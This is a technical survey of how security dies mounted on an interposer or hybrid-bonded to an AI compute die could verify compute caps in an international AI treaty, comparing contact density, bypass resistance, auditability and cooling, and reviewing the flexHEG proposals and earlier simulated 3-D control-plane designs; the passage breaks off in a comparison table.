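# Interposer-Mounted and Hybrid-Bonded Security Dies for Verifying AI Treaties

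## The two placements and what a treaty needs from them

A security die is a small, simple piece of silicon that shares a package with an AI chip, observes or restricts what the chip does, and signs reports about it. It is one proposed way for states to verify an AI treaty, such as one that caps the computing power any party may use to train a single model. Inside one country, a regulator can rely on intermediaries such as cloud providers. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an international agreement may have no such intermediary, because no single body would have every party's trust. A device that both sides have audited could serve instead, if it is close enough to the computation to observe it.

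Chip assemblers have two established ways to package a security die with an AI chip. They can mount the two side by side on an interposer, a shared slab of wired silicon, or they can use hybrid bonding to join the security die directly to the AI chip, with the wiring of the two in contact.

### Dies and packages

A die is one rectangle of silicon cut from a finished wafer. One side, called the face, has transistors and, above them, layers of copper wiring in an insulator, usually silicon oxide. A bare die is fragile and its contacts are too small for a circuit board, so manufacturers mount it in a package, which supplies power, carries signals in and out and conducts heat away. The package of a modern AI chip typically holds one or more compute dies, which do the calculations, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's weights and working data.

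Dies designed to be combined in this way are called chiplets, and they can come from different companies. AMD's white paper on chiplets (AMD, 2024) describes how an outside vendor's die can join AMD's own in a package. AMD's central "anchor" chiplet then acts as the root of trust, the component on which the security of all the others depends. A treaty reverses that arrangement, because the compute die comes from a party that its rivals may not trust, so the small extra die has to serve as the root of trust.

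### Side by side on an interposer

A silicon interposer is a slab of silicon that lies under the dies and carries fine wiring between them. In *3D Integration*, Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019) distinguish passive interposers, which hold metal layers and perhaps a few discrete components, from active ones, which also contain logic.

The standard process for advanced AI chips is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to the market-research firm TrendForce, TSMC first attaches the dies to the interposer, then attaches the interposer to the package substrate, the base of the package. The joints in the first step are microbumps, tiny solder contacts on the face of each die. The assembler turns the die face down, lines the bumps up with pads on the interposer and melts the solder. Signals between neighbouring dies then run sideways through the interposer. Power and outside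 signals come up from below along through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical conductors that pass through the interposer. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) gives dimensions for interposer TSVs from 10 by 100 micrometres (µm) to 50 by 300 µm.

In a treaty chip, the security die would sit on the interposer alongside the other dies, with its own microbumps and its own wires to the compute die, the memory or the network connection. How much data reaches it depends partly on the spare room for wiring, which may be limited. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes Hedwig, a real interposer that connects compute chiplets to their HBM. Hedwig's memory wires are 3.2 µm wide and repeat every 6.4 µm, and the paper reports a routing density near 100 per cent in the regions that carry them. Sending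 a copy of that traffic to another die would probably require extra wiring layers or a larger interposer.

### Face to face

Hybrid bonding joins dies without solder. Each die has copper pads set into the insulator on its face, and the bond fuses the pads to each other and the insulators to each other. The assembler first polishes both faces. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), the polished surface may vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, with the copper a few nanometres below it. The assembler then cleans the faces and usually activates them with plasma. A machine aligns the dies to within a fraction of a micrometre and brings them into contact. The insulators stick at once through weak intermolecular forces, and heating to 200–300 °C makes the copper expand until the pads meet and join. A single particle smaller than a micrometre can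 hold the surfaces apart over many pads.

Assemblers can bond two whole wafers and cut them up afterwards, but then both wafers must carry dies of the same size, and a defective die ruins its partner. Putting a small security die on a large compute die suggests using a machine to place individual dies onto a wafer one at a time. This is slower and makes alignment harder, but it lets the assembler use only known-good dies, which have passed their tests before assembly.

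When two dies are bonded face to face, neither has exposed contacts for power or outside signals. Knechtel and colleagues name through-silicon vias (TSVs) and wire bonds as the common ways out, so one of the dies normally has conductors running through its silicon. The bonded pair also has to connect to its memory, so in current AI products it sits on a silicon interposer beside the HBM, an arrangement the industry calls 3.5D. Choosing the face-to-face placement therefore moves the security die from the interposer onto the compute die, but the package still contains an interposer.

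### Why pitch matters

Pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections. On a square grid with a pitch of *p* micrometres, one millimetre holds 1,000/*p* connections in each direction, so

contacts per square millimetre = (1,000 / *p*)².

Halving the pitch quadruples the number of contacts in a given area. At 40 µm, a typical pitch for microbumps, a square millimetre holds 625 contacts. At 9 µm it holds about 12,300, nearly twenty times as many.

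Both figures describe current practice fairly well. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) covers Intel's disclosures at ECTC 2026, the main packaging conference. Intel ships microbumps at 45 µm, has validated 36/35 µm and is testing 25 µm. These numbers are for small silicon bridges under the die edges, not full interposers, but the solder joints are the same kind. For hybrid bonds, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* gives TSMC's own sequence of 9 µm in 2023, 6 µm in 2025 and 4.5 µm by 2029. Products lag behind the available pitches. Intel's newest hybrid-bonded server processor and a Fujitsu processor that Broadcom is now sampling both use 9 µm.

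| Pitch | Contacts per mm² | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 µm, microbump | 494 | Shipping (Intel) |
| 35 µm, microbump | 816 | Validated (Intel) |
| 25 µm, microbump | 1,600 | In testing (Intel) |
| 9 µm, hybrid bond | 12,346 | Shipping (Intel) |
| 6 µm, hybrid bond | 27,778 | On offer (TSMC) |
| 4.5 µm, hybrid bond | 49,383 | Planned for 2029 (TSMC) |

The gap could narrow if microbumps shrink. *Tiny Chiplets Enabled by Packaging Scaling* (Haque, Nalla and colleagues, 2025) reproduces industry roadmaps in which microbumps eventually reach 10 µm, and makers of stacked memory are already close to that. Shrinking them that far looks harder between logic dies. Ahmad and colleagues write that below 25 µm, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and open joints become much more likely. Woychik and colleagues put the changeover to hybrid bonding at about 10 µm.

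An HBM4 stack has a data interface 2,048 bits wide, so copying the memory traffic of eight stacks to a security die would take 16,384 contacts for the data wires, not counting commands, addresses and power. At a 40 µm pitch those contacts fill about 26 square millimetres, which may be more than the whole security die. At a 9 µm pitch they fill about 1.3 square millimetres.

The position of the connections matters as well as their number. Links between neighbouring dies on an interposer are concentrated along the facing edges. Haque and colleagues note that the capacity of these links grows only in proportion to edge length, while the computing inside the die grows with its area. Face-to-face bonds can lie anywhere the two dies overlap. *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025), a set of slides on the industry standard for links between chiplets, makes the same contrast between "shoreline"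 and "areal" connections. Its targets for data rate per square millimetre run up to 1,646 gigabytes per second for side-by-side links and start at 4,000 for vertical links at a 9 µm pitch.

Side-by-side links also need dedicated interface circuits at both ends to match protocol, frequency and voltage. Hybrid bonds don't need these circuits, according to *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026), because electrically they resemble the upper wiring layers of an ordinary chip. One widely used side-by-side interface occupies several square millimetres in an older manufacturing process, more than many complete processor cores. On a small security die, it could take up more room than the security logic, and auditors would have to check it too.

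Not every stacked arrangement has these advantages. When dies are stacked face to back, signals must pass through TSVs in one of them. Tom's Hardware quotes Broadcom figures of about 1,500 signals per square millimetre for this arrangement, compared with 14,000 for face-to-face stacking.

These densities are all upper limits. A contact on the security die carries only what the compute die's designer has wired to the opposite pad, and many contacts must carry power. Data on a wire may also go unexamined. One HBM4-class stack moves about 4.1 terabytes a second at its full rate, and a small auditable die could hardly inspect eight such streams in full, so it would have to sample them.

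### Observing, blocking and reporting

A tap copies a signal to the security die and lets the original continue. It slows the chip only slightly, and a fault in the security die does not halt the chip's work. An inline gate puts the security die in the signal path, where it can hold traffic back. Each signal then needs one contact into the die and another out of it, and any delay in the security die delays the whole system.

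A tap and a gate also differ in how far a verifier can trust them. An attacker may be able to feed a tap false data while the real data travels on. A gate prevents this because the data it checks is the data that arrives, unless a hidden second route bypasses it. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the checking processor on a critical data path, and they warn that an attacker can more easily spoof the readings of a server-management module that sits off that path. They are writing about components on a server board, but the reasoning carries over to dies in a package. Either placement can in principle host a tap or a gate.

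The die has to report what it observes to outsiders without revealing the model or the data. It can check locally that the workload kept to an agreed rule, then issue a certificate signed with a secret key held inside the die. The signature shows which die issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. The signals reaching the die could still be fake, and anyone who stole the key could forge certificates.

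### Prover and verifier

In a treaty, the prover is the state whose chips are being checked, and the verifier is the state or body that checks them. The prover keeps the chips in its own data centres and has laboratories and years of access to them. Petrie and Aarne describe such a state as a covert adversary, one that will cheat if it expects to escape detection. They cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as a commercial example, and suggest that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. The prover may also have helped to design or manufacture the hardware, so it could have planted a weakness early, such as an enclosure that is vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack.

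The prover also distrusts the verifier. Anyone who can subvert a security die that controls a chip can use it for sabotage, so the prover will want proof that the die contains no hidden switch and leaks no secrets. Joint auditing has to satisfy both the prover and the verifier.

How much protection the die needs depends on whether the parties use it for verification or enforcement. Verification aims to establish whether the prover has kept the rules, so it is enough that tampering leaves evidence inspectors will find. The evidence need not be perfect on every chip, because breaching a computing cap would take a great many chips and inspecting a random sample has a fair chance of exposing the breach. Enforcement needs stronger protection, because a state may decide to break the treaty openly, and inspectors' findings would not stop it. The chip has to stop working before the attacker gets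 past the controls or extracts the keys, and Petrie and Aarne would have a tamper response disable it permanently. They expect an openly defiant state to assign thousands of experts to find a flaw it can exploit across its whole stock of chips. A tap can serve verification, but enforcement needs an inline gate, or at least a separate line through which the security die can shut down the compute die.

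### Five criteria for comparing the placements

Coverage is the share of the compute die's activity that the security die can observe. Contact density and position set its upper limit, and the compute die's designer decides how close coverage comes to it.

Bypass resistance is how hard it is to use the compute die in a way that the security die misses or misreads. A party could bypass the security die by cutting or rerouting a connection, or by diverting some compute dies before anyone attaches security dies to them. Knechtel and colleagues point out that some stacked monitors also depend on extra logic inside the chip they monitor, and whoever designs or makes that chip can alter the logic.

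Separability is how far different parties can independently design, make, test and replace the two dies. It matters because neither side is likely to let the other manufacture everything. The UCIe Consortium, which develops the chiplet standard, advertises dies that companies can manufacture and assemble anywhere. For vertical stacks, however, it promises only constrained interoperability, because the pitches of the two dies must match.

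Inspectability is how well an inspector can check that a security die matches its audited design. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. This requires the relevant features to remain accessible after packaging.

The security die makes cooling harder, either by giving off heat itself or by lying in the path by which the compute die's heat escapes. AMD lists higher power per unit area among the drawbacks of chiplets in general. An AI operator will resist the device if the added heat forces its chips to run slower.

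No security die built for treaty use appears to exist, so the evidence on all five criteria is indirect. Policy proposals set out what such a die should do, mostly without measurements. Academic designs for stacked monitors and policed interposers include simulated overheads. Security researchers have analysed attacks on related hardware, and thermal engineers and imaging laboratories have studied packages built for other purposes. Commercial processors are the best evidence that factories can build both placements in volume, but their makers did not have to plan for an owner who wants the security die to fail.

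## What proposals for verifying AI agreements say about placement

The most detailed plans for a treaty security die come from three reports that ARIA, a British research-funding agency, commissioned on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and a report by Petrie and Aarne covers the technical options. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss international governance, where they expect the technology to have its most distinctive advantages.

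The proposals are design studies, so they can argue that known components could plausibly do the job, but they cannot show that the hardware works. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption from outside, so it does not test a die inside the package.

### What the guarantee processor has to do

In the flexHEG design, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, which checks how the owner uses the chip. Petrie and colleagues put this processor between the chip and the outside world, where it can read all data and instructions passing in and out, along with some of the chip's internal state. It can also encrypt and sign whatever leaves. The guarantee processors on many chips can pool their records into one claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a stated number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the actual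 total. If states also want enforcement, the processor can block any chip whose owner has not installed a required firmware update, perhaps every three months.

Petrie and Aarne break this down into 25 requirements, several of which depend on where the processor sits. It needs access to the chip's working data and, for enforcement, control over the chip. Third parties must be able to check it. It should work with both air and liquid cooling, barely slow the links between chips, and be compatible with AI chips from different makers, ideally at short notice. Their rough guess is that operators might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent where regulation demands it and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Production evidence bears more directly on what a security die would actually cost.

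Petrie and Aarne would also like the processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the chip's arithmetic units. They count 192 of these on a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the processor would need about half a per cent of the chip's computing capacity, much more than a simple key-storing security chip can provide.

One proposal for guarding against hidden backdoors is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the results. With three processors, matching results from two could override a corrupted third. But a single compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the chip, and each extra supplier adds another chance of that. Three small dies from three factories would probably be easier to fit on an interposer than on the face of a compute die, where each would need its own matching field of bond pads.

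Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits the user configures after manufacture. Auditors can publish and check the configuration, and the chip's regular layout may make physical irregularities easier to see. The user can also switch between configurations that do the same job in different ways, which makes it hard for someone at the factory to plant a circuit that attacks the right part of the chip.

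The firmware needs the same scrutiny. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who originated the concept, cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA as proof that software can be entirely free of exploitable bugs. That is encouraging for a die with a small, fixed set of tasks, but the result covers only software, and a flaw in the silicon could still let an attacker in.

### On the compute die or beside it

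Petrie and Aarne write that a future AI chip could carry the guarantee processor as a standalone chiplet or as part of another die. They make the strongest security case for putting it on the main chip. An attacker would find it much harder to alter signals that never leave the silicon. It would also be harder to divert chips before they receive a guarantee processor, because the same mask, the stencil that prints a chip's circuits, would print the processor and the rest of the chip.

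Neither interposer mounting nor hybrid bonding gets the full benefit of a shared mask, because the security die and the compute die are made as separate pieces of silicon. Inspectors would have to count compute dies as well as finished packages to catch diversion before assembly. Face-to-face bonding is closer to on-chip integration in one respect, because the connections are buried between the dies rather than in an interposer that extends beyond their edges.

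Putting the guarantee hardware on a separate die makes it easier to audit. Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading this hardware throughout an AI chip would make external audits difficult and tie the design to one kind of chip. They suggest putting it in a dedicated block on the chip, with a published design. But an inspector would then also have to establish that nothing in the secret circuitry around the block interferes with it. With a separate die, the parties can publish the die's whole design and examine the die before assembly.

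Nvidia reportedly already puts between 10 and 40 small control processors on each GPU, and one of them can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne consider such processors especially promising because of this access, but the processors' designs are generally proprietary, which makes them hard to audit.

Engineers also have a commercial reason to separate security functions. In *Security Helper Chiplets*, Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh note that security features in a complex chip compete with its other functions for area and power, and they explore moving those features into one central security chiplet. The chiplet is meant to protect a computing system from attack, not to check on its owner.

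Policy papers tend not to specify where the security hardware should sit. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, proposes adding a guarantee processor and enclosure "directly to AI chips". That phrase could describe a block on the compute die, a separate die beside it on the interposer or a die bonded on top. IFP gives more space to the case for using hardware at all. It argues that cryptographic proofs generated in software could verify some claims about AI but still require far too much computation at this scale.

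Timing may affect the choice of location as much as security does. Petrie and Aarne wanted hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading chip designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for frontier development. The whole changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in October 2026, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the stock of chips grew more slowly, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

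The LessWrong post *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination with respect...* estimates, based on its author's experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, that changing a die would take more than two years, but adding a small controller to a circuit board would take only a few months. A face-to-face security die would require changing the compute die, which needs matching bond pads and perhaps TSVs. A security die on the interposer might not require this change if it uses signals that the compute die already sends out. The interposer would still need to be redesigned and the package retested, so the delay would probably fall between the two estimates.

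### The interlock

For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock," an inline gate on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. This lets the guarantee processor treat the compute die as a black box. The verifier does not need to trust the die's internals or understand them in detail, so the die's designer has less to disclose.

The interlock also shows which chips are working together. A cap on training compute requires this view of the whole group, because a single chip in a huge training run performs much the same matrix multiplications as a chip doing something harmless. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator first declares which devices may send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its intended recipients, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for permission. It then generates a random key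 for its outgoing data, encrypts that key so only the approved recipients can read it, and sends it to them. Any other device that receives the data cannot decrypt it.

The protocol gives each sender one key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others at once. An attacker who breaks into one guarantee processor could therefore read or forge the traffic of every device that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne would limit forgery by having each sender occasionally sign a record of its past traffic with a private key it never shares.

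An interlock needs more capacity the closer it sits to the compute die. Petrie and Aarne work this out for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. They assume that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 simple operations, and that the chip performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. Then

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Connection on an H100 | Data rate | Computing power needed to encrypt it |
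|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, since dedicated encryption circuits could do better. But encrypting all the memory traffic appears to exceed the 5 per cent overhead that Petrie and Aarne think operators might accept under regulation, while encrypting the network traffic appears to stay within it. Memory traffic needs no encryption if the package itself keeps attackers from reaching the wires.

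A small security die might save work by authenticating only some of the traffic. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which two devices share a secret seed that determines which blocks of data carry a genuine signature. The other blocks carry dummy signatures, which an attacker cannot distinguish from genuine ones. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine signatures. This takes far less work than full encryption, but it does not keep the data confidential, and an attacker who alters only a few blocks may escape detection. Petrie and Aarne concede that the scheme makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about.

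One proposal lists four possible locations for an interlock: a block on the compute die, a chiplet near it, part of the HBM, or a separate relay or switch on the network. A chiplet near the compute die could sit on an interposer. The list does not include a die bonded to the compute die's face.

A gate on network traffic would suit the interposer rather well. The security die could hold the outgoing connections, so the compute die's only wired route to the outside would run through it. In a face-to-face stack, data might have to pass from the compute die into the security die and back to reach the exit, which would let the compute die substitute other data after the check. To prevent this, the designer would have to run the outgoing connections through the security die's silicon, making that die larger and more complicated.

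The version that Petrie and Aarne think third parties might be able to build sits outside the package. It involves replacing or reprogramming the network interface controller, which connects a server to the wider data-centre network. The controller is already on a data path and often contains encryption hardware, and operators can swap it for another company's product. It handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, a small fraction of what an in-package interlock might have to handle.

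The drawback of a controller on the wider network is that it would miss data exchanged within an NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that communicate over NVLink through their own switches. The controller could request direct access to the GPU's memory, but Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated attacker might fake the responses, which pass through several components on the way. When they wrote, Nvidia's protections for confidential data also blocked such requests from other companies' devices. An in-package die with its own connection to the NVLink or memory wires would not depend on those responses, which is the best argument in the flexHEG reports for accepting the longer wait.

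### A security die beneath the memory

Petrie is much more definite about placement in *Guaranteeable Memory*, a poster for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. He proposes an open-source "guarantee chiplet" underneath each HBM stack. According to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), such a stack already has a base die at the bottom and up to 16 memory dies above it. Everything the GPU reads from or writes to the stack must pass through the bottom.

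This third arrangement stacks the security die under the memory, beside the compute die, and connects the two dies across the interposer. The security die needs no bond pads on the compute die. Memory traffic already passes it, so there is no need to route a copy of that traffic elsewhere in the package.

Petrie describes three kinds of evidence that the chiplet could provide. It could take snapshots of the memory, for instance to record a model's weights at a given moment. It could record the instructions that the GPU fetches. It could also test the prover's account of a workload by repeating random parts of the workload. For example, if the prover claims that the chip multiplied two particular matrices, the chiplet can recompute part of the product and compare it with the original result, because it observed both matrices going to the compute die and the result coming back. It can check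 data transfers in a similar way.

Random checking works with little computing power because false claims add up. If a fraction *f* of the claimed steps is false and the chiplet checks *n* steps at random, the chance that it misses every false one is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the steps are false, 300 checks will miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time, and 460 checks about 1 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the prover cannot predict which steps the chiplet will check. The check must also tolerate tiny discrepancies, since computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

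Petrie's aim is to support trustworthy claims without relying on any other part of the system, including the compute die. The position helps with that, but it leaves gaps in coverage:

- The chiplet cannot see data that stays in the compute die's own small memories. Programmers often combine several operations so that the intermediate results never leave the die, and the chiplet would then see only the first inputs and the final output.
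- Data can arrive from another GPU and leave again without ever entering the HBM.
- Each chiplet sees only its own stack. An AI chip may spread one matrix over eight stacks, so eight chiplets would have to pool their observations.
- A compute die built to deceive could scramble data before storing it. The chiplet would notice that the contents did not match the declared workload, but it could not tell what the chip was really doing.

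The first gap may matter less than it seems for a cap on large training runs. A frontier model's weights are far too big for the compute die's internal memory, so a chip training one must keep moving them in and out of the HBM. Hidden traffic between GPUs is more worrying, because it could conceal how many chips are working on the same model. Petrie's chiplet would probably need an interlock on the network side to cover it.

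Petrie also expects the position to make tampering harder, since the chiplet lies under a stack of memory dies. He expects one design to suit several leading AI chips because they all follow the HBM standard. In the flexHEG report, he and Aarne add that HBM is difficult to manufacture and that every leading AI chip depends on it, which makes it a natural point of control.

Memory manufacturers are starting to offer custom HBM, in which the customer can add functions to the logic die at the bottom of the stack. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* lists memory controllers, self-test circuits and standard chiplet interfaces among the possible additions, and notes that factories make this die with a logic process, not a memory process. A guarantee chiplet would be a similar kind of addition, so the manufacturing looks plausible.

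Customisation could also break the common standard that Petrie relies on. NVIDIA now offers its own HBM base dies to companies that design custom AI chips, and claims the dies provide up to 30 per cent more memory bandwidth than standard HBM4e and use up to 15 per cent less memory power. If the leading chips use proprietary base dies, the treaty parties may need a different guarantee chiplet for each. They would also have to trust, or replace, a base die from a chip designer whose products the treaty is meant to check. If the only auditable chiplet fits standard HBM, an operator would have to give up the extra bandwidth to use it.

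## Simulated designs for a security die stacked on a processor

More than a decade before the flexHEG reports, security researchers designed circuits that would let a stacked die read and control a processor. The researchers, from two University of California campuses and the US Naval Postgraduate School, published the work between 2007 and 2013. They called their security die a "3-D control plane" and intended it for ordinary commercial processors, not AI chips. They tested it in simulation and on reprogrammable chips, which provides good evidence that the logic works but weaker evidence of how two bonded dies would behave.

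### An optional security die

Military and other high-security buyers want hardware protections that most customers won't pay for, and custom secure processors are expensive and lag behind commercial ones. *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration* (Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues, 2010) proposed that a manufacturer build every copy of a processor with extra connection points, sell most copies bare, and bond a security die only to the copies whose buyers want one. The processor therefore has to work normally without the security die.

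This could make a treaty easier for chip companies to accept, because they could sell the same compute die inside and outside the agreement. But it would also make diversion easy, because any compute die that the prover set aside before bonding would be a complete, working AI chip.

The group's drawings show the security die stacked face to back, with TSVs carrying the signals. A later report, *A 3D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues, 2012), notes that face-to-face bonding is also possible. The circuits are much the same either way. The group calls each vertical connection between the dies a post.

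### Four circuits for reading and controlling a processor

The processor's designer has to build in switches that the security die can operate, because the die cannot cut a wire in the processor below it. Each switch is a transistor, which passes or blocks a signal depending on the voltage at its control terminal, the gate.

Valamehr and colleagues describe four such circuits. Tapping copies a signal to the security die. Disabling stops the signal. Re-routing combines the two, so the signal reaches only the security die. Overriding replaces the signal with a value from the security die. *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration*, a companion paper by Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, gives the number of posts for each circuit.

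| Circuit | Transistors per wire | Pull-up resistor | Posts per wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping | 1 | No | 2 |
| Disabling | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Re-routing | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Overriding | 2 | Yes | 3 |

A tap needs one post for the signal and another for the command that turns the tap on. The transistor counts leave out the buffers that strengthen a signal after it passes through a switch.

Tapping all 16,384 data wires of eight HBM4 stacks would take 32,768 posts, at two per wire. The posts would fill about 2.7 square millimetres at a 9 µm pitch and 52 square millimetres at a 40 µm pitch. The designer could probably eliminate almost half of the posts by using one command post for all the wires of a bus, since the security die would read those wires together.

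The pull-up resistors keep the processor working when it has no security die. The transistor that disables a wire sits in the signal's path, so it must be on for the signal to get through. Without a security die, nothing drives the transistor's gate, so a resistor between the gate and the supply voltage holds the transistor on. A security die can overcome this weak pull and turn the transistor off. A tap needs no resistor because its transistor sits on a side branch, and the main signal gets through whether the tap is on or off.

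This default is wrong for enforcing a treaty. If a post breaks, or an attacker cuts it, the resistor turns the wire back on and the processor runs without restrictions. Cutting off the security die's power might have the same effect. A treaty chip would need the opposite default, with the compute die staying off until the security die turns it on. Reversing the resistors would not be enough, because an attacker could bond on a dummy die that connects every post to the supply voltage. The compute die would have to check for something harder to fake, such as a signed message from a genuine security die.

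The security die can also shut down whole blocks of the processor. Many chips already use "sleep transistors" to disconnect idle circuits from their power supply and save energy. Valamehr and colleagues would give the security die control of these transistors through posts. A block without sleep transistors would need two transistors and two resistors. This method could provide the shutdown line needed for enforcement while using few posts.

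### A general-purpose socket

Different security dies might need different signals, so the group also designed a socket that can act as any of the four circuits. It uses three command posts and one data post. Valamehr and colleagues report that in a 90 nm process, one socket takes up 84.1 units of area, compared with 240,000 for a simple processor core. Adding 128 sockets would enlarge that core by about 4.5 per cent.

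The sockets would take up a much smaller share of the area on an AI chip. Sockets for all 16,384 memory wires would occupy about as much space as six of these simple cores, which is negligible on a die with tens of billions of transistors. Choosing which signals to connect is harder. The 2012 report describes sockets on every signal as infeasible and suggests registers, control signals and shared buses as good candidates. The treaty parties would have to agree on the list of signals before the compute die went into production, because adding one later would mean redesigning the die.

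The socket also shows that a monitoring connection could be used for sabotage. In the group's first version, someone controlling the security die could drive a signal backwards through the tap, cause a short circuit and make the processor behave unpredictably. An improved version uses a different buffer that stops signals from entering through the tap. The group also suggests adding diodes, which let signals pass in only one direction. These measures would matter to a prover who fears the security die contains a hidden switch. They are in the compute die, so a prover who designed that die could check them without trusting the verifier.

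### What the tests measured

For the 2010 paper, Valamehr and colleagues tested the four circuits in SPICE, a program that calculates the voltages in a circuit, using predicted properties for 45 nm transistors. They simulated each circuit with and without the security die. The die could control each signal as intended, and when it was absent, the pull-up resistors held the connections on and signals passed normally. The researchers did not test a physical bond, so they could not measure how often posts would fail or how much electrical noise the posts would pick up.

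The group then designed a complete application, a monitor that stops one program from spying on another through a processor's cache. A cache is a small, fast memory that programs running at the same time may share. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, wait for the victim program to run, then time its reads of that data. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used, which can reveal the victim's encryption key.

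The monitor prevents this by locking parts of the cache. For each cache line, the security die stores whether the line is in use, which program it belongs to and whether it is locked. The die taps the address of every read and write. If a program is about to displace another program's locked line, the die overrides the cache's write signal, so the line stays in place. On a small ARM processor, this would take fewer than 100 posts. The processor also needs either two new instructions or an extra register to mark which reads and writes should lock a line.

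Valamehr and colleagues compiled the monitor and a simple cache for an FPGA:

| Design | Maximum speed | Size (lookup tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Cache and its controller | about 151 MHz | 468 |
| Monitor | about 217 MHz | 291 |
| Both together | about 151 MHz | 749 |

The cache ran just as fast with the monitor as without it. The monitor was more than half the size of the cache circuit, but the cache was very simple, so the ratio would be different in a commercial processor.

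These speeds do not include the time a signal takes to travel between two dies. For that delay, Valamehr and colleagues used an earlier worst-case estimate of 0.29 nanoseconds, for a connection from one corner of a die to the opposite corner of the die above. At 217 MHz, each monitor cycle takes about 4.6 nanoseconds. Adding the delay brings this to 4.9 nanoseconds, well below the cache's 6.6, so they concluded that the monitor would not slow the cache.

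That conclusion depends on the slow clock of an FPGA. A 2 GHz chip has only 0.5 nanoseconds per cycle, and the worst-case delay would use more than half of it. This is unlikely to matter for a tap, because the security die can examine its copy a few cycles later. But an override has to arrive before the processor acts on the original signal, so the designer would have to place the relevant circuits directly above one another or let the processor wait. Huffmire and colleagues acknowledge that timing is a significant problem, especially when the two dies are made with different manufacturing processes.

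The group also simulated how cache locking would affect ordinary programs. They ran programs from the standard SPEC2000 collection, first with a 32-kilobyte cache and then with a quarter of it locked. With the locked cache, the programs completed an average of 0.2 per cent fewer instructions per cycle. The results omit seven programs that the group could not build or run. The slowdown comes from having less cache available, so it applies to this one security policy and does not measure how much a stacked die would slow a processor in general.

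Valamehr and colleagues take their estimates for taps alone from a 2006 analysis by Mysore and colleagues, who wanted to use a stacked die to help programmers find errors. Even under very pessimistic assumptions, the taps enlarged the processor by less than 2 per cent and added no noticeable delay. Most of the extra area was for the vertical wires that bring each signal up through the processor's metal layers. This is the most relevant estimate for treaty verification, which could work with taps alone, but it is based on processors and stacking technology from twenty years ago.

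The 2012 report also describes two designs that ran on an FPGA board. One gives every memory address one of four secrecy levels and makes the processor skip instructions above a program's level. The other encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. Both worked with short test programs. The simulated security die and the processor shared the same FPGA, so the tests covered their logic but not the connection between two separate dies.

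The secrecy-level design also shows how hard it would be to follow everything a chip does. Its security die contains a copy of the processor's control circuitry and works through each instruction alongside the processor, calculating the secrecy level of the result. This is manageable for a small processor that handles one instruction at a time. But an AI chip performs many thousands of operations at once, so such a security die would have to be almost as complicated as the chip itself. Checking random samples of the work, as Petrie proposes for his memory chiplet, looks much more practical.

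The journal version of the work, *A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues, 2013), lists manufacturing a prototype stacked chip as future work. The project's final report, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, describes the project's methods as "detailed simulations and design prototypes". Neither mentions a finished stacked chip.

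### The comparison with a co-processor

The 2010 paper compares the stacked die with a co-processor, a separate security chip elsewhere on the circuit board. Valamehr and colleagues took the figures from earlier publications:

| Location of the security functions | Width of the connection | Clock speed | Highest data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the processor itself | 1–16 bytes | over 2 GHz | about 32 GB/s |
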